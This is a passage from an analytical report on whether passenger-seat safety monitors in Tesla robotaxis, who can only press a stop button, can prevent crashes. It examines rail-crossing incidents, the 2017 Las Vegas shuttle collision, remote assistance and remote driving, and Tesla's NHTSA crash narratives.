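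Other reports support his account of the software's trouble with crossings. NHTSA told NBC News that it had raised the problem with Tesla, according to Bloomberg's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025). Six owners described problems at crossings to NBC, and four of them supplied videos. Their cars were running the driver-assistance version, which is related to the robotaxi software but may not be identical to it.

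A stop command is what a monitor needs before the car reaches the tracks, but it could be fatal once the car is on them, because the car needs to get off and the monitor has no accelerator.

Joshua Brown, a Tesla owner in Texas, was in the driver's seat with Full Self-Driving engaged, waiting at a lowered crossing arm, when by his account the car suddenly drove forward. He took "a full second" to react, then floored the accelerator. The car broke through the arm and crossed the rails less than two seconds ahead of the train, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ crashed through railroad gate seconds before train* (2026), whose writer had watched the dashcam footage.

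Braking might also have saved Brown if the car had been far enough from the rails when he reacted. But he had both pedals, and he chose between them after looking at the road ahead. A monitor in the same situation could only order a stop and hope the car came to rest before the rails. If it was too late for that, it might be safer to press nothing and let the car continue, but that is hard to ask of someone trained to stop the car when it goes wrong.

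A Waymo car in Texas stopped between the crossing arm and the tracks, and a train passed within inches of it, according to MotorBiscuit's *Waymo Robotaxi Misses Train by Inches in Texas Railway Crossing Breach*. Waymo confirmed that no passenger was aboard. Standing still was better than creeping forward, but a person at the wheel could have reversed a little if there was space behind.

### Other dangers that stopping does not remove

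Road junctions pose the same problem as crossings, usually with less at stake. FuelArc News' *Tesla Robotaxi Stops Mid-Intersection After Running a Red Light* describes a rider's video in which a robotaxi turns left from the wrong lane against a red light. The safety operator steps in, and the car stops mid-intersection, blocking traffic for 45 seconds before completing the turn. This second-hand summary deserves less weight than Lee's footage or Tegtmeyer's own words. If it is accurate, the intervention may have prevented a collision during the turn, but it left the car stopped where cross traffic could hit it.

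Stopping cannot replace steering when the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance. At 30 mph, the monitor in the example above needs 33 metres to stop, even with hard braking. If a car door opens 15 metres ahead, the robotaxi will reach it before the brakes come on. A driver with a 1.0-second reaction time would probably hit it too, with less than two metres left to act. If the door opens 25 metres ahead, the driver has time to brake hard and steer around it if the next lane is empty, but the monitor can only reduce the speed of the impact.

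Stopping the car also does not protect it from the vehicle behind, and may make a collision with that vehicle more likely. Most of the incidents that Uber recorded with its test cars before the Tempe crash were rear-end collisions. Hard braking gives a following driver less time to react, so the braking that best protects a pedestrian in front is also the most likely to get the car hit from behind. Tesla may have set Stop in Lane to brake more gently for this reason, but that is speculation.

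The Austin cars sometimes created this danger without a monitor intervening. On the first day, Edward Niedermeyer, an author and longtime critic of Tesla, filmed a robotaxi from outside as it braked hard near parked police cars that were not in its way. It nearly stopped twice on a public road, which he called "downright unsafe". In another video, a car braked while driving into the setting sun, with nothing apparent in front of it.

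### The wrong lane, with no stop

On the opening day, a car drove erratically for several seconds and the monitor did not stop it. Rob Maurer, an investor and former Tesla podcast host, was filming from the back seat. The car entered an intersection from a left-turn-only lane, hesitated, and swerved right instead of turning. It then continued into a lane for oncoming traffic (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla Robotaxi videos show speeding, driving into wrong lane*, 2025). The steering wheel jerked back and forth during the manoeuvre, and the car crossed a double yellow line to get back to the correct side.

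Carrier Management reports that the car was in the wrong lane for about 6 seconds, while Value the Markets' *Musk's 'robotaxis' draw regulatory scrutiny after video shows one driving* gives 10. The two counts may start at different points.

"Obviously we're on the wrong side of the double yellow lines here," Maurer said in his commentary, as quoted by Fortune. He added that he did not consider it a safety issue because no vehicles were in sight, though the car behind had honked. Teslarati reports that the monitor did not intervene.

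Even 6 seconds is long enough to press a button, so the monitor either chose not to or could not decide. Choosing not to would have been reasonable, because Stop in Lane would have left the car standing on the wrong side of the road, facing any oncoming traffic, until somebody got it moving. The lane was empty, so letting the software steer the car back was probably the better choice.

It still meant trusting software that had just made a serious mistake. A safety driver would have steered back across the line or, better, stopped the swerve when the wheel first started to wobble. The video is good evidence of what the car did, but it shows little of what the monitor saw or thought, and nobody has published an account of that.

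### Stopping in lane or pulling over

A monitor who wants to end the ride safely may have two choices, Stop in Lane and Pull Over, since the riders' Pull Over button was very probably also available from the front seat. Stop in Lane is quicker and more predictable because the car halts roughly where it is, and the software has to do little more than hold its course and brake. However, it leaves the car stationary where other drivers do not expect it.

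Pulling over gets the car out of traffic if it works, but it takes longer and relies on the same software that has just worried the monitor. If the car has failed to detect a cyclist on its right, telling it to pull over to the right could steer it into the cyclist.

The early videos show that the pull-over could go wrong even when the rest of the ride had gone well. Dirty Tesla pressed the button to get out early, and the car tried to let him out in the middle of a left-turn lane. Tesla's support staff resumed the ride, and the car went to a petrol station instead. This took about a minute. In the ride that ended partly inside an intersection, the car stayed there for about 55 seconds, by Electrek's timing, sticking out into a traffic lane, and Gizmodo reports that everyone got out there.

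Stopping in a bad place is more dangerous where traffic is fast. According to the OECD's *Tesla Robotaxi Malfunctions on Dallas Highway, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026), a robotaxi in Dallas missed a turn in April 2026 and tried to pull over on a highway; the passenger, Chris Ramos, felt unsafe, and someone had to intervene. Software generated that summary, so its details may be unreliable.

Whether the monitor should tell the car to pull over or stop immediately depends on whether they trust it to keep driving safely for about ten more seconds. If a rider feels ill or a tyre is losing air, the software is probably still driving well and can look for a place to pull over. If the car is about to hit something it has not detected, the monitor should stop it immediately, even if that blocks the lane. A camera fault is a harder case, because stopping leaves the car in traffic and pulling over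 relies on the faulty cameras.

### The Las Vegas shuttle, November 2017

The NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* is the fullest investigation of an operator who had a stop button but no driving controls within reach. It covers a collision, too slow to hurt anyone, that involved a small electric shuttle in downtown Las Vegas on 8 November 2017, the shuttle's first day of carrying the public.

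The French company Navya had built the shuttle, and the public transport operator Keolis ran it. It followed a mapped 0.6-mile loop, making only right turns, at no more than 16 mph. It had no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. An attendant rode with the passengers and could press either of two emergency stop buttons on the wall. Pressing one turned off the motor, applied three types of brakes and switched on the hazard lights.

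The attendant could also use a hand-held controller to drive the shuttle and sound its horn. Attendants regularly used it to load the shuttle onto a tow truck or drive around an obstacle. On this trip, the controller was in a closed compartment at one end of the cabin.

The shuttle turned onto South 6th Street just after noon with seven passengers and the attendant aboard. A lorry with a long trailer was backing into an alley ahead. The shuttle detected the lorry at 45 metres and began to slow at 30 metres. It was programmed to stop 3 metres short of any obstacle. The attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution when the lorry was 3.1 metres away, but by then the shuttle was moving at only 0.56 mph and would have stopped almost immediately anyway.

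The lorry kept moving towards the shuttle as the attendant and passengers waved at its driver and the attendant struck the window with his palm. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the lorry's right front tyre hit the shuttle's lower left front corner. The damage was minor, and both vehicles stayed in service.

The lorry driver had seen the shuttle and knew it was automated. He assumed it would stop at a reasonable distance, looked the other way to check on a pedestrian in the alley, and hit the shuttle as he turned his attention back. Police cited him for backing into an exit-only alley.

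In a passage quoted by Quartz, passenger Jenny Wong said "the shuttle just stayed still" while the people aboard could see that the lorry was going to hit them. Jeff Zurschmeide, a journalist taking photographs on the ride, looked back and saw about 20 feet of empty street behind the shuttle. He wrote in Digital Trends' *I was on the self-driving bus that crashed in Vegas* that most human drivers would have reversed into that space or sounded the horn. He suggested giving the attendant a horn, apparently unaware that the controller in the compartment already had one.

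The attendant told investigators that he had considered switching to manual mode but had very little time. He also said that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, and Keolis confirmed this policy. Yet when Keolis applied to import the shuttle, it had told NHTSA that trained drivers would be in a position to take control if needed, which was barely true of an attendant who first had to open a compartment.

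The NTSB named the lorry driver's reversing, and his expectation that the shuttle would leave him enough room, as the probable cause. It listed one contributing factor, the attendant's inability to readily take over the driving in an emergency. It noted that the attendant could not sound the horn without easy access to the controller. Keolis then changed its policy so that attendants took the controller out at the start of each trip and kept it available.

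It is less certain that the controller would have prevented the collision. With it already in his hand, the attendant would have had ample time in eleven seconds to sound the horn, and the lorry driver would probably have heard it. Reversing would have been harder because he would have had to activate manual mode after an emergency stop, check behind him and steer with a device he normally used in a yard. He might have reversed safely or backed into another car.

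The attendant was awake, watching the road and quick enough with the button, but the NTSB counted his lack of control as part of the cause. That finding would apply even more strongly to a passenger-seat monitor facing the same lorry, because the shuttle carried a device that could drive it from inside the cabin. In a Model Y, the monitor could lean across and try the horn on the steering wheel, but would have to get into the driver's seat to back the car away, which would probably take more than eleven seconds.

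## Getting a stopped car moving again: remote help or a change of seat

A stop command can leave a robotaxi standing in a traffic lane or halfway across a junction, and a monitor in the passenger seat has no pedal to move it. Robotaxis also get stuck without a command when the software can't find an acceptable way forward. There are four main ways to get the car going again.

| Way of moving the car | Who is in control | Time taken | Exposure to traffic |
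|---|---|---|---|
| The system tries again | The ADS | Seconds if the way clears; 45 seconds in one reported case at an Austin junction | Everyone waits inside the car, wherever it stopped |
| Remote assistance | The ADS, with advice from a control room | Seconds at Waymo, by its own account; about a minute on one filmed Tesla ride | The same |
| Remote driving | A remote driver | Tesla has not published it | The same until the car moves, then whatever risk the remote driver adds |
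| The monitor takes the driver's seat | The monitor | Perhaps half a minute, which is a guess | The monitor may have to walk round the car and open a door into the next lane |

Letting the system try again is the simplest option, and it is often enough. A delivery van blocking the street, for example, will eventually leave. But waiting doesn't help if the obstacle is permanent or the software keeps misinterpreting the scene. A monitor can often recognize this before the software detects it, and can call for help.

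### Advice that the car can refuse

In February 2026 Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Six described remote assistance, in which the car goes on driving itself. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, lets its remote staff advise a lorry but not drive it. A lorry that gets no answer should still be able to make itself safe, for instance by leaving the motorway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

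Waymo's reply to Markey gives the most detail on how remote help works. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to a pool of agents. An available agent with the right certification looks at the scene, sends back an answer and returns to the pool. This takes seconds on average. Meanwhile, the car keeps making its own decisions and usually resolves the question before the answer arrives.

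The car can also reject or postpone the agent's suggestions. In one of Waymo's examples, the car held off on taking a suggested route because it detected a cyclist about to cross it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, then rejoined the road when the agent proposed it.

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. So few can cover the fleet because they only respond to requests from the cars and do not watch them. A car that has stopped in a dangerous place without detecting the danger may therefore get no help. A safety monitor in the car would notice, and this is one of the more useful things a monitor can do without pedals.

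The car can reject a remote agent's advice, but this offers limited protection, because a car that requests advice when it cannot interpret a scene may be poorly equipped to judge that advice. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the NTSB found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

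### Why Tesla lets its remote staff drive

Tesla's letter to Markey, dated 26 March 2026, lists more powers for remote staff. They can give the car advice, change its destination, reboot its systems, lock or unlock its doors and move it a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive it.

A remote driver can connect to a car only when Tesla's software assigns them to a request for help. The system then checks the connection quality and the car's condition before accepting commands. According to one answer in the letter, the remote driver can take over at 2 mph or less, but according to another, the car must be stopped. Once the remote driver has taken over, the 10 mph limit applies.

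Tesla says it allows this so that it can promptly move a car from a "compromising position" without waiting for emergency crews or a Tesla field representative to recover it by hand. That is a good reason when the car is empty or carries only riders, but a weaker one when a Tesla employee is already sitting next to the driver's seat.

Tesla does not mention safety monitors in the letter. It says that remote staff step in only when the ADS or a rider requests help, and that they can talk to a rider over the car's audio link. Its crash reports describe two occasions when a remote driver took over after a safety monitor asked for help. Tesla may count the monitor as a rider, or it may have a separate procedure for monitors that it left out of the letter.

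Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo says it has never used this tool outside training. At Tesla's 10 mph limit, a car has 25 times as much kinetic energy as it does at 2 mph.

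None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its remote staff step in. Tesla also skipped his question about crashes in which remote staff had played a part, although two had already happened. Waymo declined to answer that question, and Motional reported no such crashes. Markey (2026) then urged NHTSA to investigate the companies' remote operations.

### Five crashes with a remote driver

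In May 2026, Tesla stopped redacting its reports to NHTSA, and the public learned what had happened in the first two crashes. In July 2025, a robotaxi in Austin stopped on the right-hand side of a street and would not go forward, so the monitor asked for support. A remote driver took over, sped up and turned left across the street. The car went "up the curb and made contact with a metal fence", according to the filing quoted in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026).

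The car was travelling at 8 mph. The monitor had minor injuries and did not go to hospital, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*.

In January 2026 another Austin monitor asked for help with navigation. The remote driver took control once the car had stopped, drove straight ahead and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. The collision scraped the front left wing and tyre. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) lists a monitor as present in both crashes, and the car that hit the barricade had no passengers.

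Both remote drivers stayed barely within Tesla's 10 mph limit, which is fast for someone who has just connected to a stuck car and is seeing the street through its cameras for the first time. A 2 mph limit would have slowed the recovery by a few seconds and made the impact trivial.

The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026. The car had stopped on a dead-end residential road, and while a remote operator was helping it, it went onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla describes the stump as "hidden" in its narrative, which appears in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.

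Two more crashes followed in August. In Dallas, a car had stopped on a residential street between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and a remote driver moved it forward into the SUV at about 0.4 mph. In Austin, a remote driver guiding a car down an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster hit the dumpster at about 1 mph. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* takes these details from Electrek and reports only property damage in both crashes.

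Tesla had reported 36 robotaxi crashes by then, and UA.News counts only these five as involving a remote driver. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* remarks that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision. This must be true, because companies don't file crash reports about interventions that go well. The five crashes show how remote driving can fail, but estimating how often it fails would require the total number of remote drives.

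### Who was in the car

The first two cars certainly carried a monitor. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places that person "behind the wheel", but the narratives record only that a monitor was present. If Engadget is right, someone in each car had a brake pedal and did not prevent the crash.

Engadget's wording is probably a mistake, because Tesla put its Austin monitors behind the wheel only for motorway trips, and both crashes happened on streets. Still, either monitor could have changed seats before the crash, and the narratives might not include that.

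The three later cars were probably empty. The Houston narrative mentions no monitor, whereas all 17 of the earlier Austin narratives do. Tesla also listed the operator in the Houston crash and the two August crashes as "Remote (Commercial / Test)", an entry it had not used in any earlier report. If a monitor had been aboard, Tesla would presumably have chosen the form's combined in-vehicle and remote category. This is only an inference from how Tesla filled in the form.

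### Whether a monitor can overrule a remote driver

None of the sources named here shows whether a monitor can override a remote driver. Tesla does not discuss it in its letter, and the narratives of the fence and barricade crashes do not mention a monitor trying to do so.

The Stop in Lane button may still work while a remote driver is controlling the car. Tesla says the car's own system grants the remote driver access and enforces the speed limit, so the onboard computer is still involved, and Tesla could have programmed it to respond to the button. Tesla could equally have disabled the button to avoid conflicting commands. Opening a door in autonomous mode makes the car park, but Tesla does not say whether this also happens under remote driving.

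Even a working button might not have prevented the July crash. If the car travelled 10 metres before reaching the fence, accelerating evenly to 8 mph, that would have taken between five and six seconds, enough time to press a button. But the monitor had just asked for this help and expected the car to move, so a left turn could easily have looked like the start of a sensible manoeuvre until the car was close to the kerb.

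During an ordinary ride, the monitor watches software and has at least one documented way to stop the car. When a colleague drives remotely, the monitor may have no way to stop it, even though the colleague has a worse view of the street than the monitor does. Tesla could fix this cheaply by making Stop in Lane override the remote driver and telling both employees that it does.

### Delay and the view from the control room

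Remote driving is much more sensitive to delay than remote assistance. A remote assistant's advice is usually still good if it arrives half a second late, and the car checks it against what is ahead. But a remote driver sees a picture that is out of date, and each steering or braking command then takes more time to reach the car.

Stefan Neumeier and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of delay on 28 people in a driving simulator. A delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to make their driving worse. The office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the study as suggesting that such a delay can make remote driving dangerous. That goes a little further than a small simulator experiment can support, and the danger depends heavily on speed. In 300 milliseconds, a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 27 centimetres at 2 mph.

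The companies' own figures fall on both sides of that value. Waymo reported a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, reported 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds to reach the control room and 80 to get back. Tesla gave no figure, although its delay matters most because it is the only one of the seven that lets remote staff drive at up to 10 mph.

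Delay does not explain all of the crashes. At 0.4 mph, the speed of the Dallas collision, the car moves about 5 centimetres during a 300-millisecond delay. The remote driver more likely misjudged the gap between the car and the SUV, and may also have misjudged the gap in the dumpster crash.

Remote operators are known to have trouble judging gaps through a camera. In a 2007 review of research on remotely operated robots, Jessie Chen, Ellen Haas and Michael Barnes listed a restricted field of view and poor depth perception among the things that make operators perform worse. Most of that research concerned machines unlike a Model Y, which has cameras on all sides. But a camera can cover an area without showing clearly how far away something is, and a driver in the seat can lean over, use the mirrors or get out and look.

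Electrek adds that a remote driver has no physical feel for the vehicle. That may have mattered in Houston, where somebody in the car would have felt it tilt as it left the road. But a person at the wheel might not have seen the stump in the grass either.

### Taking the driver's seat

A monitor in the driver's seat would almost certainly have handled the Austin alley or the barricade better than a remote driver did, though the car in the alley probably had no monitor. The hard part is moving the monitor from the passenger seat to the driver's seat.

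The monitor's door is on the right, which is the kerb side when the car has stopped at the edge of an American street. To get to the driver's seat, the monitor has to walk round the car and open the left-hand door towards passing traffic. In the middle of a junction, there may be traffic on both sides. Climbing across the centre console avoids the traffic, but a large screen and the steering wheel make this awkward, and not every employee could do it.

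The car must also stay still in the meantime. Leaving the door open should make it park, but before stepping in front of the car, a careful monitor would still want the control room to confirm that it has parked.

Changing seats is easy on a quiet street, but walking round the car in a live motorway lane would be reckless, which is a good argument for having the monitor behind the wheel before the trip starts. If the car has stopped on a railway line, the monitor should first get everybody out and away from the track, because nobody can be sure how long changing seats will take or whether the car will then move.

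There is little evidence of how often Tesla's monitors changed seats. The clearest hint is Dirty Tesla's video of the near miss in a car park, but it does not show the change itself. None of the narratives that Alvarez lists includes a seat change, but they would not include one that ended without a crash.

It is therefore unclear why the monitors in the fence and barricade crashes asked for remote help when they could perhaps have driven the cars themselves. Tesla may have forbidden it, or traffic may have made it unsafe to get out. The company may also have wanted its remote drivers to practise while a monitor was still aboard, since they would later have to work without one. That would be a reasonable aim, but it would have been better to start the practice in an empty car park.

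Changing seats is not an option in a standard Cybercab, which has no driver's seat. When Motional's control room cannot help a car, the company leaves it stopped and, if necessary, sends nearby staff. This takes longer than remote driving, and the car may block a lane for several minutes, but the person who moves it can see what is around it.

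## What the crash reports show about crashes a monitor did not prevent

Tesla reported 17 crashes of its Austin robotaxis between July 2025 and March 2026, all with an employee aboard. These reports are the best public evidence of crashes that a monitor failed to prevent or had no chance to prevent. Tesla calls the employee a "safety monitor" each time but does not say which seat they were in. It was very probably the front passenger seat, because none of the crashes happened on a motorway.

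### What Tesla has to report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A robotaxi can also be involved in a crash without touching anything if its steering, braking or acceleration contributed to someone else's collision. If a monitor's stop command made two cars behind the robotaxi collide, Tesla would normally have to report it.

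Tesla has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, involves a pedestrian or cyclist being struck, or leaves a vehicle needing a tow. It reports milder crashes monthly. The $1,000 damage threshold for monthly reports does not apply if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or an object. Tesla therefore has to report a $50 scrape from backing into a pole, but not a $500 dent from another driver hitting the robotaxi's bumper.

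This makes the list most complete for crashes in which the system drove into something. A monitor aboard may make it even more complete, because an employee can feel a tyre brush a kerb and report it to the company.

Companies that report late or untruthfully risk fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. Even so, many of Tesla's reports arrived several months or more after the crashes, which led NHTSA (2025) to open an audit in August 2025. Tesla blamed its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. Some of the late reports had been due within one day, a deadline that the current order no longer includes, so the audit probably concerned mostly older crashes of customers' cars. The audit is still a reason not to assume that the Austin list is complete.

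### Narratives withheld until May 2026

The most useful part of a report is the narrative, the company's brief description of what happened. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for the narrative and two other entries, but asks them to mark only the words that need protecting. Tesla marked the whole text every time. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the agency keeps marked text confidential until its chief counsel rules on the claim, so a redaction does not mean NHTSA accepted Tesla's claim.

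Tesla was the only company reporting ADS crashes that withheld its narratives completely, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Tesla argued that publishing them would harm it financially because competitors could use the information to judge its progress.

While the narratives were secret, people had to guess what had happened from a few entries such as the speed and the object, and in one case this made Tesla's record look worse. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* listed a September 2025 crash as "Collision with cyclist", but the narrative later showed that a pedicab had clipped the mirror of a robotaxi waiting at a red light.

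Tesla was filing unredacted crash narratives by 20 March 2026, a date given in one of them, and they became public in May. Between those dates, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, asked NHTSA to stop companies from redacting entire narratives (IIHS, 2026). Tesla still withheld the narratives of four Cybercab crashes in September 2026, in test cars with a driver at the wheel, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*.

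Tesla wrote the narratives itself, and the other entries in the reports contain mistakes. When Tesla refiled one report, it wrongly stated that an airbag had gone off and that the car had needed a tow, and then had to correct it. Another report still lists the robotaxi as towed after a crash in which only its mirror touched anything. That could be the same mistake, left uncorrected.

### Who hit whom

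In eight of the 17 crashes, another road user ran into the robotaxi. Six of those robotaxis were standing still. An SUV, a car and a truck rolled into the backs of three, and a motor scooter bumped a fourth from behind. A pedicab clipped the fifth, and a city bus turning right scraped the sixth with its bicycle rack.

A stop command cannot protect a robotaxi that has already stopped. A safety driver could have sounded the horn or rolled forward, but might not have had time, because the SUV and the car had been waiting behind the robotaxi and moved off too early, which gives the person in front almost no warning.

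The other two robotaxis were moving slowly. One was creeping forward at 2 mph in a slip lane, giving way to cross traffic, when an SUV hit it from behind. Electrek asks whether the system's hesitant driving makes such crashes more likely. That is plausible, because a driver who sees the car in front start to move may look left for traffic and follow. A monitor could not have corrected the hesitation without an accelerator.

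In the last of the eight crashes, a car reversed the wrong way out of a parking aisle. The robotaxi slowed to 6 mph and steered left, but the car still hit the robotaxi's right side. Sounding the horn would have been more useful than stopping sooner, which might have helped or might only have changed where the car hit.

Only two people were hurt in the 17 crashes, and both were monitors. The monitor in the slip-lane crash reported pain and sought medical evaluation. Tesla first listed that crash as property damage only and later added the hospital visit, according to *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026). The other monitor was in the car that a remote driver steered into a fence, one of two crashes that happened under remote driving.

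In the remaining seven crashes, the car made contact with something while the system was driving. Electrek concludes that the system was not at fault in most of the 17 crashes. Other road users caused at most eight, so this is true only if the two remote-driving crashes are also counted as not the system's fault.

### The seven contacts

The speeds, objects and parts of the car below come from Tesla's reports, which Alvarez and Electrek list in full. The last two columns give the calculated distance at which a person must first see the hazard to stop in time. They use the same illustrative figures as the section on stopping: a reaction time of 1.0 second, an extra half second for the monitor's button, and hard braking at 7 m/s².

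| Date | What the robotaxi touched | Part of the car | Speed | Monitor needs | Safety driver needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Metal chain at a car park entrance | Not stated | 6 mph | 4.5 m | 3.2 m |
| September 2025 | Dog | Front right bumper | 27 mph | 29 m | 22 m |
| October 2025 | Trailer hitch sticking out into the street | Mirror, side not stated | 18 mph | 17 m | 13 m |
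| December 2025 | Kerb, after a puncture | Right rear tyre | 17 mph | 16 m | 12 m |
| January 2026 | Parked tow truck | Left mirror | 4 mph | 2.9 m | 2.0 m |
| January 2026 | Wooden electrical pole, while reversing | Rear end | 1 mph | 0.7 m | 0.5 m |
| January 2026 | Kerb, while reversing into a parking space | Right rear tyre | 2 mph | 1.4 m | 1.0 m |

Neither the narratives nor NHTSA's data show whether an employee could have prevented any of these crashes. The judgements below are the author's own and rest on descriptions only a few sentences long.

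A robotaxi carrying one passenger was driving between a parked heavy tow truck and a parked car when its left mirror touched the truck's bed (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-13644* (2026), which reproduces NHTSA's record). The car was moving at 4 mph, so a monitor who saw the problem three metres ahead could have stopped it in time. But the monitor was sitting on the right and would have had to judge a gap of perhaps a few centimetres on the far side of the car. The gap to the parked car on the right is much easier to judge from that seat.

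A safety driver sits next to the left mirror and could have steered slightly right if there was room, or stopped and backed out. So a stop command could have prevented this crash, but a driver would have had a considerably better chance. Tesla's narrative does not include the width of the gap or whether the monitor tried to stop the car.

In one crash, the robotaxi came to a blocked alley, started reversing and backed into a pole at 1 mph (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-13645* (2026)). A stop command had a better chance of preventing this crash than the others, because a car at that speed takes more than two seconds to travel a metre. But the pole was hard to see, since a monitor normally faces forwards and the mirrors are set for the empty driver's seat. The monitor would have had to turn round, or watch a rear camera picture if the screen showed one.

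A safety driver could have used the mirrors, and could have steered as well as braked. The narrative does not cover how far the car had reversed or which way the monitor was looking. If the monitor was watching the road ahead while the car backed up, better training would have been a cheap remedy.

A robotaxi hit a metal chain at 6 mph while turning left across two lanes of oncoming traffic into a car park (Platform Aeronaut, *Report 13781-11687*, 2026). To prevent the crash, the monitor would have needed to see the chain from 4.5 metres away, which is nearly the length of the car. The recorded time was 01:25, so it was probably dark.

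Stopping might also have been the wrong choice. If the chain hung close to the road, stopping just short of it would have left the car's rear end in the oncoming lanes with a passenger inside, which is more dangerous than touching a chain at 6 mph. A safety driver could have noticed the closed entrance and avoided turning in, or could have stopped and then moved the car out of traffic. The narrative does not include the chain's distance from the road, whether it blocked the whole entrance or which part of the car it touched.

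In May 2026, another robotaxi hit a thin chain across a car park entrance in Dallas at 5 mph (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15399*), so Tesla had not reliably fixed the problem eight months after the Austin crash. Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars that were liable to hit chains, gates and other barriers, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*.

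The robotaxi was approaching a green light when a dog ran into the junction from the right. The car slowed and steered left, but the dog kept coming and hit the bottom of the front bumper, which pushed it into the path of a van (Platform Aeronaut). The dog was last seen running back towards the street.

A stop command would probably have made no difference, because the system was already braking by the time a monitor could have pressed the button. It would have helped only if it made the car brake harder than the system did, and Tesla has not published either braking rate. A safety driver needs about six metres less to stop, which might have been enough, but the narrative does not give the distance to the dog.

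A similar crash in San Francisco suggests that even a driver would have had little chance of preventing the collision. In July 2025, a dog chasing a ball ran out from between parked cars in front of a Zoox test car, a converted Toyota with an operator at the wheel. The car braked but still hit the dog at a recorded 13 mph, and the operator took over only afterwards (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-11514*).

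**The trailer hitch.** After a robotaxi turned left onto a residential street, its mirror hit a trailer hitch that stuck out into the road from a driveway (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-11986* (2026)). A safety driver who noticed the hitch would have steered slightly around it and carried on. A monitor, who could not steer, would have had to spot it 17 metres away, soon after the turn, and stopping the car would have blocked the street. Tesla does not state which mirror was hit. If it was the right one, the hitch passed close to the monitor's window and should have been easier to notice.

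In the December crash, uneven pavement punctured the right rear tyre, which then touched the corner of a kerb as the car pulled over. Stop in Lane would have avoided the kerb but left the car in traffic with a flat tyre. Letting the car pull over was the better decision, and the monitor may have made it deliberately. A driver might have steered round the bad pavement, though Tesla did not say in its narrative how visible it was.

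The other kerb was at the edge of a parking space that the car was reversing into (Platform Aeronaut, *Report 13781-13646*, 2026). A stop command would have worked, but the monitor cannot see a rear tyre from inside the car. A driver can usually see it in the door mirror, although many drivers still hit kerbs. The narrative does not describe any damage, and there may have been very little.

So a stop command had a realistic chance of preventing four of the seven crashes, all at 6 mph or less, though with the chain it might have created a worse danger. A safety driver would have had a better chance in all four, and probably in the trailer crash too.

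### Tesla's entry for the operator

In its reports on the tow truck, pole, chain, trailer hitch and parking-space crashes, Tesla entered "None" in the field for the driver or operator. NHTSA uses that category for a car in which nobody shares the driving task. Tesla therefore told the government that its monitors had no responsibility for watching the road, which is hard to reconcile with the "active human supervision" it reportedly claimed for the same cars.

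The "None" entry also makes the data harder to use. Tesla chose it again for a June 2026 crash whose narrative mentions no monitor (Platform Aeronaut). Readers therefore have to check the narratives to tell cars with a monitor from cars without one, and they cannot do so where a company has redacted the narrative.

### Reports since March 2026

NHTSA had 43 reports of Tesla robotaxi crashes by November 2026, up from 22 in July. The highest speed was 29 mph and the median was 1 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, citing Electrek's analysis. The robotaxi was therefore stationary or barely moving in at least half of the reports.

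Many of the later crashes involved cars with no monitor, so they need a separate comparison. In Austin in April 2026, a robotaxi with a monitor aboard was waiting at a red arrow when a pickup truck that had stopped behind it moved forward and hit it (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15017*). Asianet Newsable describes another rear-end crash, at a stop sign, with only a monitor in the car. It resembles one of the March crashes but may be separate, since Tesla recorded a passenger in the car in the March crash. A stop command would not have helped in either case.

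In August 2026, a Cybercab with a monitor aboard drove into a large, water-filled pothole in a car park at 5 mph, according to AutoGuide. The monitor's presence is less certain than in Tesla's own narratives, because UA.News describes the same crash without mentioning a monitor and AutoGuide discloses that it used AI to write its article. It is still plausible, because Tesla had not yet opened the Cybercab to the public.

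At 5 mph, a monitor using the Model Y's button would need to react a little under four metres from the water. A large puddle is easy to see from there, but its depth is hard to judge, so the monitor may have had no reason to stop. Many drivers would have steered round it to be safe, with almost no effort. To be as cautious, a monitor has to stop the ride, and in a standard Cybercab that perhaps means pulling the door lever, unless employees have another control. A monitor who stopped for every puddle would make the car nearly unusable in the rain.

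### One crash every 57,000 miles

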